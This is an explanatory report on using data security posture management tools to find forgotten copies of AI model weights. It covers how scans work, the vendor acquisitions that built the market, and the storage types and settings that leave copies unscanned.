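# Data security posture management tools for finding forgotten model weight files

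## What the tools do and what counts as a forgotten weight file

Data security posture management (DSPM) software searches an organisation's cloud accounts, file shares and databases for sensitive data, then reports where that data is stored and who can access it. Organisations buy it because they have lost track of what they keep. Vendors call this untracked data "shadow data". *What is data security posture management (DSPM)?*, an explainer from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, lists old storage buckets, duplicated exports and copies that developers made for themselves as examples.

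Forgotten copies of model weights are an unusual kind of shadow data that companies have when they train AI models. Weights are the very large set of numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Engineers copy them many times during ordinary work, and some copies remain after they are no longer needed. Vendors sell DSPM tools for finding lost data, but they designed the tools for data other than model weights.

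Palo Alto Networks' product documentation, *Data Security Posture Management*, lists as targets personal information, health records, payment-card data, financial records covered by American accounting law, and corporate secrets, which usually include passwords and access keys. According to Microsoft's *About data security posture management*, Defender for Cloud counts a store as sensitive if its scanner detects a "sensitive information type" that the customer has chosen to treat as sensitive. Customers can add their own types to the built-in ones, and Microsoft warns that the scan might not detect every type. Cloudflare adds intellectual property to the usual list. Weights are intellectual property in the ordinary sense, but listing that category doesn't show that a vendor's software can recognise a file of raw numbers as belonging to it.

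Two related kinds of tool are less useful for finding forgotten weight files. Cloud security posture management (CSPM) checks infrastructure settings, such as whether a bucket is open to the public, but not the data stored there. Data loss prevention (DLP) mainly monitors data in motion, such as customer records that an employee pastes into a chatbot. A forgotten copy isn't moving and may be in a correctly configured bucket, so neither kind of tool is likely to flag it.

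### A scan in five steps

Cloudflare divides a DSPM tool's work into four phases: discovery, classification, risk assessment and remediation. Dividing the early phases further is more useful for finding one particular file, because the tool can miss the file at several points before risk assessment.

1. Reach the store. The tool needs permission to read the account, and its makers must have built support for that kind of store.
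2. List the files. The tool collects names, sizes and dates.
3. Open some of them. Reading everything in a large cloud estate is slow and expensive, so tools take samples. Microsoft's scanner selects containers that might hold sensitive information and reads up to 20 MB of each file that it scans there.
4. Recognise what they are. A sensitive-data classifier compares the sampled contents with the types on its list. In Microsoft's product the customer can also set how confident a match must be before it counts.
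5. Raise a finding. The tool labels the store, adds what it has learned about exposure (who has access, whether the data is encrypted) and puts the result in front of a person.

The steps run in order, and a copy that drops out at one step normally never reaches the next. A partial exception is that Palo Alto Networks also offers to locate "orphaned snapshots, shadow backups, and stale assets", a function it lists under storage costs, separately from classification. This could surface a stray copy of a model without any classifier recognising it. The copy would appear as an item to delete to save money, and the person reading the list might never learn what it was.

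### Weights, and the places that hold them

A neural network performs a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, also called parameters here, are the learned numbers in that arithmetic. Training can last for weeks and machines fail, so the training software saves the state of the model at intervals in files called checkpoints. A checkpoint from the middle of a run usually also contains the optimiser state, the extra numbers needed to continue training, which can make it several times larger than the weights alone. The developer removes these extra numbers for deployment.

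Large checkpoints are awkward to handle as single files, so the software splits them into numbered files called shards, with names like model-00001-of-00030.safetensors. The .safetensors extension indicates a common format for weights that puts a short description of the contents before the raw numbers.

These files can be in several kinds of storage. One is a bucket, a container in cloud object storage, where each file is an object that programs fetch over the network by name. If versioning is on, the provider keeps the old version of an object when somebody overwrites or deletes it, but an ordinary listing shows only current versions. Providers also offer archive storage classes, which cost less per gigabyte but make the data slower or more expensive to read. In the cheapest classes, somebody has to request a restore and wait, sometimes for hours, before any program can open the file.

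A volume is a virtual disk that a cloud machine uses much as a laptop uses its own drive. A snapshot is a copy of a volume at one moment. The provider stores snapshots separately from the volume, so a snapshot can remain after both the volume and the machine are deleted. A program can't request a list of the files in a snapshot, as it can with a bucket. To see the files, a scanner has to turn the snapshot back into a volume or read its file system some other way.

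### How spare copies arise

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) considers five environments where a developer has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, internal use, public service through an API, and sites where a separate organisation runs the model. Someone has to deliver the weights to each environment, usually by copying them.

Suppose a training run crashes, and an engineer copies the last checkpoint into a bucket near another cluster to resume the run there. Nobody deletes the copy afterward. Or suppose an evaluation team downloads the shards to the disk of a rented machine, and a nightly backup takes a snapshot of that disk. The team properly deletes the machine when it is finished, but the snapshot remains. Transfers also leave copies, because the sender often packs the files in one temporary location and the recipient unpacks them in another.

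Some copies of the weights leave the company. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI stated in October 2023 that it did not distribute unreleased weights outside the company and its technology partner Microsoft. Even this restrictive policy allowed a second organisation to hold the weights, and the developer's scanning tool may not have permission to read that organisation's accounts.

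RAND distinguishes copies that people make on purpose, such as backups and research teams' local copies, from copies that people keep by accident, such as leftover training checkpoints and the researcher's copy "that was meant to be temporary". Deliberate copies can cause the same trouble if the security team doesn't know about them. A weight file is forgotten when it still exists but the developer has stopped keeping track of it. Nobody has disguised it or tried to hide it from a scanner, so finding it is a different and easier problem than finding a stolen copy that an adversary has hidden.

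### Why an untracked copy matters

Access rules, logs and alarms protect only the bucket where they were set up, not a duplicate in another account. RAND therefore classes additional, less secure copies as a way of bypassing the primary security system, and notes that a thief can steal the weights through such a copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive. According to RAND, the thief then needs little more than computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which might be inferable from the structure of the weights.

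A weight file's size offers less protection when nobody monitors outgoing traffic. A 140 GB copy can leave over a one-gigabit connection in about 19 minutes. RAND assumes that frontier models, whose weights reach terabytes, are easier to guard because unauthorised copying of so much data is easier to monitor or prevent. That assumption is reasonable for a store whose outgoing traffic is monitored.

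The evidence that attackers exploit spare copies mostly involves other kinds of data. RAND cites attackers who accessed Uber's database backups in a less secure non-production environment, and a stolen laptop that held personal data on 17.5 million American veterans and service members. Its other examples are discarded hard drives and a USB stick that an airport employee dropped in the street. None of these cases involves model weights. RAND also counts at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, but it does not trace either leak to a forgotten copy. The argument therefore rests on analogy, but the analogy is close because a backup bucket works the same way whether it holds customer records or model weights.

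RAND recommends centralising all copies of the weights on a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems. Its report grades security in five levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Centralisation appears at level two, which aims to stop most opportunistic professional attackers. RAND calls it critical because many other controls depend on it. The experts RAND consulted disagreed substantially about levels four and five but converged on the first two, so control over copies is a fundamental measure. Level three adds dedicated devices for weights and software interfaces that make copying harder even for authorised staff, but these measures, like centralisation, apply only to the copies that a developer knows about.

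European rules have since addressed the same concern. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), describes the code as a voluntary tool that providers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts prepared the code, which was published on 10 July 2025. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the chapter that deals with weights.

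That chapter does call for a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds unreleased model parameters. The registry is its measure for meeting the first objective under that heading, accountability over all stored copies. The next item calls for alerts when someone copies parameters to an unmanaged device. A signatory may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose parameters are already free to download, and the duty to protect any model's parameters ends once its developer publishes or securely deletes them.

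A registry lists only what people or software have entered in it. An engineer who forgot about a checkpoint probably did not register it, and an automatic backup may create a snapshot that isn't in the registry. To learn whether the registry is complete, the developer has to compare it with the contents of the storage accounts. A DSPM scan is one possible way to do that.

### Five forgotten copies

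A constructed example makes it possible to follow particular files through the five steps. A developer has trained a model with 70 billion parameters and has not released it. Each parameter takes 2 bytes, so the weights take 140 GB:

70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140,000,000,000 bytes

The developer stores the model weights as 30 safetensors shards of about 4.7 GB each. The official copy is in a monitored bucket and listed in the registry, but five other copies are not.

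| Copy | Where it lies | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| A | In a bucket that the DSPM tool can already read, under the original shard names | An engineer put it there to resume an interrupted run |
| B | In a bucket, but only as an old object version or in an archive storage class | Somebody deleted the files while versioning was on, or an automatic rule moved them to cheaper storage |
| C | On a snapshot of a deleted machine's disk | A nightly backup ran while the machine was evaluating the model |
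| D | In a bucket, as one compressed archive whose name ends in .dat | An engineer packed the shards for a transfer and chose the name in a hurry |
| E | In the cloud account of a partner that serves the model to customers | The developer sent it under contract, and the partner kept it after moving to a newer version |

Copy A is the easiest to find, and a tool that misses it is unlikely to do better on the others. Copy D, the archive, has an odd name only because someone was careless, although it looks a little like an attempt to hide the file. Unlike with the other copies, the developer may have no technical way to look for the partner's copy and may have to rely on the contract.

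Storage bills are unlikely to reveal forgotten weight files. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a 140 GB copy costs $2.80 a month, a tiny fraction of the cost of training. A cost report that ranks stale data by potential savings would place such a copy far down the list.

A tool has found a forgotten copy when it raises a finding that leads a person to the data store and gives them reason to suspect it holds a model. A forgotten copy that the tool doesn't report is a miss. Listing the copy's bucket in an inventory of ten thousand buckets, with no label or alert, does not count as a report, because nobody would have a reason to look inside.

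## How acquisitions built the market

Many of today's DSPM tools began at small start-ups founded around 2020. From 2023 onward, larger security companies bought the start-ups and added the scanners to their own product suites. A developer searching for forgotten checkpoints may be using a scanner that one company designed and another sells. The new owner's main business might affect which stores the scanner reads, and its reasons for buying the start-up give some idea of what it expects customers to look for.

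### Where the category came from

The term spread through Gartner, a research firm whose yearly Hype Cycle reports chart how mature new technologies are. The category first appeared in the *Hype Cycle for Data Security, 2022*, according to Security Today's *Concentric AI Included in Newly Created Data Security Posture Management Category* (2022). Gartner's definition covered where sensitive data is, who has access to it, how people have used it, and how secure the data store or application is.

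IBM's *What is data security posture management (DSPM)?* credits Gartner with first identifying DSPM in that 2022 report. Nedvedovich (2022), head of marketing at Sentra, one of the start-ups, wrote in *Ahhh, So That's Why Everyone's Talking About DSPM* only that Gartner had recently "recognized" a new category. It is unclear from either account whether Gartner invented the phrase or took it from vendors. Some of the companies are older than the report. Laminar dates from 2020, and Polar Security and Flow Security from 2021. Gartner also listed one vendor, Concentric AI, under data access governance and data discovery, which suggests that the new name partly regrouped products that companies already sold.

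The early products catalogued cloud data. Laminar advertised automatic discovery and classification of data across the three big American clouds and Snowflake, a hosted database service, with a risk score to help decide which data stores needed attention first. Its scanner was "agentless", so customers didn't have to install software on each machine. Polar's software scanned public clouds for sensitive records. Sentra promised that sensitive data would keep the right protection even after someone copied or moved it.

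Sentra's promise is close to what a model developer needs, because a forgotten checkpoint is a duplicate that somebody moved. But like Gartner's definition, the promise covers only sensitive data, so it helps only if the scanner recognises the checkpoint as sensitive.

### The deals

IBM bought Polar about eight months after Security Today's article. According to SiliconANGLE's *IBM buys data security startup Polar Security in reported $60M deal* (2023), Polar had raised $8.5 million in seed funding, and the monitoring company Datadog was also thought to be interested in buying it. CRN's *IBM Acquires Startup Focused On Securing Cloud And SaaS Data* reported that IBM planned to add Polar's software to Guardium, its line of data-security products.

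Rubrik, which sells backup software, and Palo Alto Networks also bought DSPM start-ups later in 2023. CrowdStrike followed in March 2024, and CRN's *CrowdStrike To Acquire Data Security Startup, Boosts Guidance* described the company as the latest vendor to enter DSPM by buying a start-up. Proofpoint (2024) announced its agreement to buy Normalyze that October.

| Announced | Buyer | Target | Price | What became of the product |
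|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | IBM | Polar Security | About $60 million, reported | Added to Guardium |
| 8 August 2023 | Rubrik | Laminar | $105 million initially | Joined to Rubrik's backup and recovery products |
| 31 October 2023 | Palo Alto Networks | Dig Security | About $400 million, reported | Prisma Cloud DSPM |
| 5 March 2024 | CrowdStrike | Flow Security | Undisclosed | Planned as part of Falcon Cloud Security |
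| 29 October 2024 | Proofpoint | Normalyze | – | Planned as part of Proofpoint's main security platform |
| March 2025 | Google | Wiz | $32 billion | A cloud-security suite that includes DSPM |
| 15 October 2026 | Proofpoint | Varonis | About $6.3 billion | Deal pending; the companies plan a combined platform |

Similar deals joined Tenable to Eureka Security, Netskope to Dasera, Forcepoint to Getvisibility, and Veeam, another backup company, to Securiti.

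The reported prices for the start-ups are rough. When Rubrik announced the Laminar deal, one source told the news site TechCrunch that the price was more than $100 million, and two others put it at $200 million to $250 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rubrik acquires data security startup Laminar for reported $100M+* (2023). Rubrik had to disclose a figure when it later filed to list its shares. It initially paid $105 million, including $91 million in cash, according to Calcalist's *Cyber unicorn Rubrik files for IPO*. Laminar's shareholders also received the start-up's remaining funds, and Rubrik held back another $23.8 million to pay Laminar's executives over time. These payments, and stock grants not counted in the $105 million, may explain part of the gap between that figure and the higher estimates. The figures for Polar and Dig also come from TechCrunch. IBM didn't disclose terms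 for Polar, and SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Dig Security for reported $400M* (2023) reports that the companies in the Dig deal didn't either.

IT Masters Mag's *Proofpoint adquiere Varonis por $6,300 millones de dólares* (2026) calls Google's purchase of Wiz one of the largest on record in the security industry. The price isn't comparable with those of the other acquisitions because Wiz was already a broad cloud-security company. DSPM was only one part of its suite, which also has a module for listing AI models.

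The acquiring companies argued that customers had too many separate tools. In its announcement of the Dig deal, Palo Alto Networks (2023) cited a survey in which more than 75% of respondents said that the number of single-purpose tools they used created blind spots. CrowdStrike (2024) similarly argued that attackers exploit the gaps between products that customers have combined. The argument has some merit for a developer looking for stray weights, because a suite that already has permission to read every cloud account could begin a data scan without the security team negotiating access again.

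Absorbing a start-up also takes time. Security Boulevard's *A Refocus on Data and Identity for DSPM* (2024) noted that Gartner had not yet featured CrowdStrike prominently for DSPM, and attributed this to the work of integrating Flow's technology. The article promotes Symmetry Systems, a competing vendor, so it isn't a neutral source. Palo Alto Networks did close its purchase quickly, on 5 December 2023, according to the company's *Enabling a comprehensive cloud data security solution for the Generative AI era* (2023).

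### Varonis and the remaining independents

The start-ups Polar, Laminar and Dig together cost about $565 million on the figures above, less than a tenth of what Proofpoint agreed to pay for Varonis. Varonis is also a more established company, about two decades old, with some 2,800 employees according to Israel National News' *Israeli-founded cybersecurity firm Varonis to be acquired by Proofpoint for $6.3 billion*. Its software finds and classifies sensitive files, limits who can open them and watches for suspicious use.

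Proofpoint is offering $49.75 a share in cash for Varonis. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Proofpoint's $6.3B Acquisition Of Varonis* that this is 52 percent above the closing price on 22 June, just before the first rumours of a sale. Thoma Bravo, the private equity firm that owns Proofpoint, is supplying equity and debt.

Proofpoint's purchase of Varonis isn't complete. On 30 October 2026, Coker (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, still described it as an agreement expected to close in the first half of 2027. Varonis's shareholders and the regulators must approve it first, and Market Business News reports that the two companies will operate independently until it closes. The agreement has an outside date of 15 July 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Varonis Systems to be acquired by Thoma Bravo-backed Proofpoint* (2026), a summary of Varonis's regulatory filing. Either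 side may normally walk away after an outside date. The termination fees are $211.7 million for Varonis and $423.3 million for the buyer. Varonis told its customers that their contracts and products were unchanged, so for now a developer has to assess the two companies' scanners separately.

Cyera is the most prominent DSPM company that hasn't been acquired. Investors valued it at $12 billion in June 2026, as Verdict's *Cyera secures $600m funding round, reaching $12bn valuation* reported, up from $9 billion in January. The Information's *Cyera's $800 Million Haul Shows Cyber Fever Hasn't Broken* has since reported talks about a $20 billion valuation. BigID, Sentra and Symmetry Systems also built DSPM products outside the large suites.

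Cyera is becoming a suite vendor itself. It made five acquisitions in the year before its June funding round, and its products now include data loss prevention and identity management as well as DSPM. Globes' *Goldman Sachs invests $400m in Cyera* reports that it completed its $1 billion purchase of Oasis Security in September. Oasis manages the identities that AI agents and automated programs use to log in to company systems. Cyera's chief executive, Yotam Segev, said that current buyers were mainly early adopters and that much of the potential market was still far from widespread adoption, so the company's $12 billion valuation depends mostly on customers it has yet to win.

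### Whether the owner determines what a tool reads

Buyers can't reliably guess a tool's coverage from its owner, judging by what the companies have published. A scanner needs access to a store before it can do anything, and each kind of company already has access to different stores. So a buyer could reasonably expect a backup company's scanner to cover backups, which might include copy C in the running example, the snapshot of a deleted machine's disk. They could also expect a cloud-security company's scanner to cover disks and buckets, and an email-security company's scanner to cover mostly documents.

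The former Dig product now belongs to Prisma Cloud, a cloud-security suite. Prisma Cloud's *Supported Assets* lists the stores whose contents the suite classifies: buckets in all three big clouds, some file shares, many kinds of database, and Microsoft's OneDrive and SharePoint. The list doesn't include ordinary disk volumes or snapshots. The software reaches databases that customers run on their own cloud machines, but this is narrower than reading whatever files are on the disk. The same page states that Prisma Cloud monitors most cloud assets for usage and misconfiguration, so a volume could appear in the inventory without the scanner classifying its files. The product therefore only partly fits the rule, which predicts disks and buckets for this owner, because it classifies buckets and office documents but doesn't list disks.

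Netskope's *Connecting to EBS Volumes Data Stores* explains how to scan volumes attached to Amazon's cloud machines, though the rule gives no reason to expect this from a company that mainly does network security. The instructions are on Dasera's old help site, which now has Netskope's name on it, but they don't show whether Dasera built the feature before the sale. Customers have to connect each volume themselves. The feature skips any file over 1 GB, so they can't rely on it to find large weight files such as the shards in the running example, which are about 4.7 GB each.

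The evidence for Proofpoint and Rubrik is weaker because it comes from announcements, which describe intentions as well as working features. Otto (2026), in *Proofpoint to buy Varonis for $6.3 billion*, calls Proofpoint an email-security giant, so the rule predicts a scanner for documents. But Digitalisation World's *Proofpoint to acquire Normalyze* describes technology for public clouds, hosted applications and a customer's own data centres. If the description is accurate, Proofpoint bought Normalyze to reach data stores that an email company doesn't normally see.

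The rule would help most with Rubrik, since forgotten snapshots are a kind of backup. Rubrik (2023) said that buying Laminar would bring together "cyber recovery and cyber posture", meaning restoring data after an attack and finding and protecting it beforehand. *Rubrik Acquires Laminar*, by the analyst firm Forrester, explains that backup companies had come to see security gaps in live systems as equally important. Rubrik already managed backups and wanted a tool for live data, which is nearly the reverse of what the rule assumes. Rubrik didn't promise in its announcement that Laminar's scanner would open the backups. Even if the scanner did, it might miss a snapshot that an engineer made outside Rubrik's software.

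The start-up's original product may be a better guide to coverage. Laminar, Dig and Normalyze all offered to discover and classify data across several clouds, although their buyers were in different businesses. Two sets of product instructions and two announcements are a small sample, but they show that a developer shouldn't infer coverage from a product's name. The developer has to check the current list of supported stores, which may be under a name the start-up never used.

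Ownership can still affect coverage through licensing. Prisma Cloud charges one credit for each data asset in a customer's cloud infrastructure, whatever its size, so a developer with thousands of small buckets has a reason to exclude those it considers unimportant from the scan. These could easily include an engineer's temporary bucket, and the scan would then miss any checkpoint left there.

### Weights as a reason to buy

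The stated reasons for several of these deals mention AI, but usually as something that reads or spreads a company's data. For example, a company worried that an AI assistant can open its payroll records needs a tool that finds those records and checks the assistant's permissions. A developer worried about a stray checkpoint needs a tool that recognises the model. The two tasks share only the early steps of a scan, when the software connects to a data store and lists its files.

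None of the buyers' stated or reported reasons for the DSPM deals mentions protecting model weights. IBM bought Polar because of shadow data, which had grown as companies moved to the cloud during the pandemic, according to Help Net Security's *IBM acquires Polar Security to address the growing shadow data problem* (2023). Rubrik wrote about recovering from cyberattacks and knowing where data is. Palo Alto Networks argued that generative AI was spreading sensitive data across more cloud services, including vector databases, which store text in a form that AI systems can search. CrowdStrike listed generative AI applications among the places where company data ends up.

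The shadow-data argument applies to model weights in principle, because a leftover checkpoint is untracked and valuable, which is the problem IBM described. An acquirer could therefore extend its product to cover weights without changing the product's stated purpose. But none of the acquirers committed to doing so in these statements.

Proofpoint's reasons for the Varonis deal are more explicitly about AI. The Paypers' *Proofpoint agrees deal to acquire Varonis* summarises them as securing the data that feeds AI models and governing how employees and AI agents use it. Varonis's chief executive, Yaki Faitelson, came closest of any executive to mentioning the models when he said, "Our mission is to secure AI and the data that powers it," as quoted by Israel National News. Securing AI could include securing weights, but the plans the two companies described concern sensitive data, access permissions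 and agent behaviour. The remark is therefore poor evidence that either company had weight files in mind.

This emphasis probably exists because far more companies use AI models than train large ones, and a company that only uses a model through another firm's service has no weights to lose. A vendor that wants to sell to thousands of businesses will earn more by improving its detection of customer records than by adding support for checkpoints.

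Two AI developers agreed to buy security companies in October 2026, though neither target is a DSPM vendor. Cohere agreed to buy AISLE, which builds systems that find and fix unknown software vulnerabilities, according to Coker. Anthropic agreed to buy Opaque Systems, whose technology uses hardware protections to let organisations run AI workloads on sensitive data. Coker reports that Opaque's team will help strengthen security controls across Anthropic's models. That might include protecting weights, although he doesn't mention them. This kind of hardware protection applies only to workloads set up to use it, so it wouldn't help Anthropic find a forgotten copy of the weights.

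## Which buckets, volumes and snapshots a scan reaches

Before a DSPM tool can search a cloud account, someone has to connect it to the account and give it read permission. The tool then queries the cloud provider for a list of the account's buckets, disks and databases. It can list a store without reading its contents, and it is often unclear from product pages whether "coverage" means that a store is listed or that its contents are read.

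### How a tool learns that a store exists

Palo Alto Networks' *Amazon Web Services provider permissions* describes the process for Cortex, another of the company's security platforms. When a customer connects an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account, Cortex generates a template that creates roles in the account. A role is a set of permissions that an outside program can use without a password of its own. One role can read settings throughout the account, which is enough to list what is there. If the customer also turns on the DSPM feature, another role can read and decrypt the contents of buckets.

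The customer can run the template for one account or for a group of accounts under common management, in which case every account in the group receives the roles. Cyera describes a similar read-only role in a white paper from about 2022 or 2023, and says customers can script the setup so that new accounts connect when they are opened. This is useful because an account opened for one short project is a likely place for a forgotten checkpoint.

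New storage in a connected account needs no further setup. According to Microsoft's *Support and prerequisites for data security posture management*, Defender for Cloud discovers new Azure storage accounts within 24 hours and new AWS or Google buckets within 48 hours. A forgotten copy of model weights may go unnoticed for a year, so a delay of up to two days hardly matters.

Accounts stay unconnected for ordinary reasons. Microsoft's setup requires administrator permissions on each AWS or Google account, so a research group that runs its own account has to cooperate. An engineer may have opened an account on a company credit card, outside the set of accounts that the security team manages. The developer may also rent machines from a provider that the tool doesn't support. Palo Alto Networks' *Supported assets in Cortex Data Security* lists the Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle clouds,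 some hosted services such as Snowflake and Databricks, and databases and file shares in a customer's own data centre. It lists no company that specialises in renting out GPUs, the chips that do most AI training.

A scan can miss some regions of a connected account. Microsoft's sensitive-data discovery covers Amazon S3 buckets in 15 AWS regions and Google Cloud buckets in eight Google Cloud regions. Engineers often use whichever region has GPUs available, so they could easily leave a checkpoint in a region that isn't covered. Cortex scans all regions of a connected AWS account, according to Palo Alto Networks' *AWS security capabilities and deployment planning*.

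Settings can also exclude stores. Sensitive-data discovery is off by default for customers who already had a Defender plan when Microsoft added the feature. Palo Alto Networks' *How to configure the scanning settings for supported services* explains that Cortex administrators can deselect whole services for a particular account. Microsoft also tells AWS customers to check that no policy blocks the scanner's connection to their buckets. A security team might write such a policy to lock down a bucket that holds weights, and an engineer who later copies that bucket's settings to a temporary bucket would copy the block too.

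The developer's tool has no role in the partner's account, so it misses copy E at the first step, however good its classifier is. The partner may run its own DSPM tool, but the findings would go to the partner's staff, who may see nothing wrong with an old model version in their own bucket. The contract could require the partner to grant the developer a read role or share its scan results. The role would have to cover more than the buckets that serve the model, because the leftover copy could be elsewhere in the partner's account.

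### Buckets: old versions, archive classes and keys

A tool can list the name, size and storage class of each object in a bucket without a decryption key. To read an object's contents, it needs the key if the object is encrypted, and the object has to be in a form the tool can fetch.

According to AWS's *Supported storage classes and formats*, Amazon Macie, AWS's scanner for sensitive data in S3, analyses an object only if it is in a general-purpose bucket and in one of six storage classes. These include the standard class, the cheaper classes for data that programs seldom read, and Glacier Instant Retrieval, an archive class from which programs can read immediately. Macie doesn't retrieve or analyse objects in Glacier Deep Archive, the class for data that almost nobody needs. It also skips S3 Express One Zone, which a training team might choose because AWS designed it for very fast access.

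Macie also retrieves only the latest version of each object. When an engineer deletes a shard from a bucket with versioning on, S3 makes a delete marker the latest version, which leaves Macie nothing to analyse. Macie therefore misses copy B whether somebody deleted the files or an automatic rule moved them to Deep Archive.

The archived form of copy B would show up in Macie's bucket inventory, which reports the number and total size of the objects in each bucket that Macie couldn't analyse. The bucket's entry would show 30 such objects taking up about 140 GB. That total also includes video, images and every other format that Macie doesn't support, and nothing in the entry would suggest a model, so the figure would mainly help somebody already looking for weights. AWS describes the total as covering unsupported storage classes and formats, so the deleted form of copy B may not appear in it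 at all.

Other vendors publish less about archives and old versions. Microsoft's tool reads Google buckets only in the Standard class, which excludes Google's three colder classes. Palo Alto Networks doesn't state that Cortex reads old versions. The permissions it lists for DSPM allow the scanner to list buckets and fetch objects, but AWS has separate permissions for old versions. The scanner's role also includes AWS's general read-only policy, so it could probably read them.

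Scans can also miss data because of how it is encrypted. Cloud providers encrypt stored data, and a customer can either rely on the provider's key or create a "customer-managed" key with its own rules about who may use it. Microsoft states that Defender for Cloud can't discover data under a customer-managed key on S3, although it can on Azure. A developer that protects its weights carefully is likely to use such keys, and a copy made inside the same account may well be encrypted with one. On S3, that copy would be harder for Microsoft's scanner to read than an ordinary file under the provider's key. Cortex asks for permission to decrypt with any key, but on AWS each key has its own policy, which can still deny access.

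A bucket that the scanner can read may still be missing from search results. Defender's search tool, Cloud Security Explorer, shows a container in Azure object storage only if the scanner has found sensitive data in it, the public can access it, or a replication rule copies its contents. A private, unreplicated container holding only unrecognised weight shards would not appear.

### How a scanner opens a disk

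A cloud provider handles a virtual disk as numbered blocks, so it has no list of files to give a scanner. Vendors therefore use "agentless" disk scanning, in which they copy the disk and examine the copy on their own machine. The procedure is roughly the same across products.

1. Take a snapshot of the volume. The customer's machine keeps running and isn't affected. Wiz either creates the snapshot itself or, if the customer hosts the scanner, works with the customer's own permissions.
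2. Copy the snapshot under a key that the scanner can use. Cortex obtains permission to decrypt with the customer's key, encrypts the copy again under a key of its own, and shares it with the scanning account.
3. Make a new volume from the snapshot. AWS does this for its malware scanner in a separate service account in the same region.
4. Attach the volume to a scanning machine and mount it. Mounting means that the machine's operating system interprets the blocks as folders and files.
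5. Walk through the folders and open files, subject to limits on how many and how large.
6. Delete the temporary snapshot and volume.

The scan can fail at several of these steps. Microsoft's *Enable agentless machine scanning* gives the most detail on these failures, describing the disk scanner in Defender for Cloud. That scanner covers only running machines, so it skips one that somebody switched off and forgot. It also skips a whole machine if any of its disks is an Azure Ultra Disk or Premium SSD v2, both high-performance types. If a disk has a customer-managed key, the customer has to grant three extra permissions in the vault that holds the key.

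Disk size also limits what a scan reaches. On Azure, the scanner supports machines with up to six disks and 4 TB in total, and above 4 TB it scans only the operating system disk. Suppose an evaluation machine has a 200 GB system disk and a 4 TB data disk that holds the 140 GB of shards. The total is 4.2 TB, so the scanner scans only the system disk and misses the shards.

The mounting step fails if the scanning machine can't interpret the file system. Microsoft excludes ZFS, which is common on large storage servers, and disks that belong to a Linux RAID set. In a striped RAID set, the operating system spreads each file across several disks in small pieces to make reading faster. In a set of four, each disk holds about a quarter of every shard, and a scanner that mounts one disk alone finds no usable file system. Trend Micro also doesn't scan disks that RAID or LVM, another method of combining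 disks, has joined into one file system. Machines that load large models often combine disks for speed, so this exclusion probably affects AI developers more than most customers.

Some products read data from a disk without mounting it. Cyera's white paper describes reading a few sectors directly through an AWS interface to see whether the volume contains database files, then fetching only the relevant parts. This avoids copying the whole disk, but a check for database files would not lead the scanner to read model weight shards.

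A scan can start from an old snapshot as well as from a live disk. AWS's malware scanner for backups, for example, takes the identifier of an existing snapshot, machine image or backup, and a full scan examines all the files in it, according to AWS's *How does Malware Protection for Backup work?*. AWS's *Quotas for Malware Protection for Backup* lists a maximum of 2 TB per snapshot and six supported file systems: NTFS, XFS, ext2, ext4, FAT and VFAT. The service also skips snapshots in cold storage, the disk equivalent of an archive class.

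The scanner is no use for finding weights as it stands. If a security team ran it on copy C, it might open all 30 shards and return "no threats found". But it shows that AWS allows old snapshots to be scanned, so a DSPM vendor that doesn't open them has made a product choice. AWS also records why a scan didn't happen, and its *Monitoring scan statuses and results in Malware Protection for Backup* lists separate codes for denied access, excessive size and an unsupported snapshot. A DSPM tool that published the same codes would let a developer see which stores the tool had never examined.

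### Running machines, unattached disks and orphaned snapshots

On a product page, "volumes" could mean disks attached to running machines, unattached disks kept after their machines were deleted, or snapshots left after both machine and disk were deleted. Vendors call the last kind orphaned snapshots, and Copy C is one. The table lists what each vendor has documented about opening these stores.

| Product | Date of documentation | Disk of a running machine | Unattached disk | Orphaned snapshot |
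|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks Cortex | Undated, online October 2026 | Classifies volumes | Not stated | Lists backups; disk snapshots not on its classification list |
| Microsoft Defender for Cloud | Undated, online April and May 2026 | Scans for software, vulnerabilities, secrets and malware, not sensitive data | Not covered | Not covered |
| Netskope | Undated, online October 2025 | Classifies volumes that the customer connects one at a time | Not stated | Not stated |
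| Zscaler | Undated, online December 2025 | Scans disks of AWS and Azure machines | Not stated | Not stated |
| Wiz | Undated | Scans machines | Not stated | Not stated |
| Orca Security | Undated | Scans files on machines | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cyera | Undated, about 2022–23 | Reads databases on volumes | Finds them; describes reading databases | Finds them; describes reading databases |
| Varonis | 6 April 2026 | Classifies volumes; examples are databases | Not stated | Finds and classifies them; examples are databases |
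| AWS Macie | Undated | No | No | No |

The entries for running machines make coverage look better than it is, because some vendors open disks for purposes other than classifying data. Microsoft's disk scan inspects the machine's software and looks for secrets and malware, while its separate sensitive-data scan covers buckets, Azure file shares and managed databases but no machine disks. Datadog's *Agentless Scanning* describes taking snapshots of running machines' volumes to list their installed software. The extra AWS permissions that Datadog requires for sensitive-data scanning are for reading S3 buckets and using keys. Either product may therefore mount a disk that holds a checkpoint without running a data classifier on it.

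It is unclear how Cortex scans volumes and whether it reads ordinary files on them. Palo Alto Networks lists EBS volumes (AWS's virtual disks) and Azure and Google disks as storage that it classifies. But the DSPM-specific permissions include none for making disk snapshots, and the company describes its agentless disk scan as a search for vulnerabilities. The data scan presumably uses the same route as that scan, or one that the documentation doesn't describe. Prisma Cloud's *Use Cases* says that the company's older DSPM product scanned volumes for "DB engine fingerprints", meaning signs that a customer had installed a database there. The Cortex documentation lists such databases separately from EBS volumes, which suggests that Cortex now reads ordinary files too. A customer would need to confirm this with a test file.

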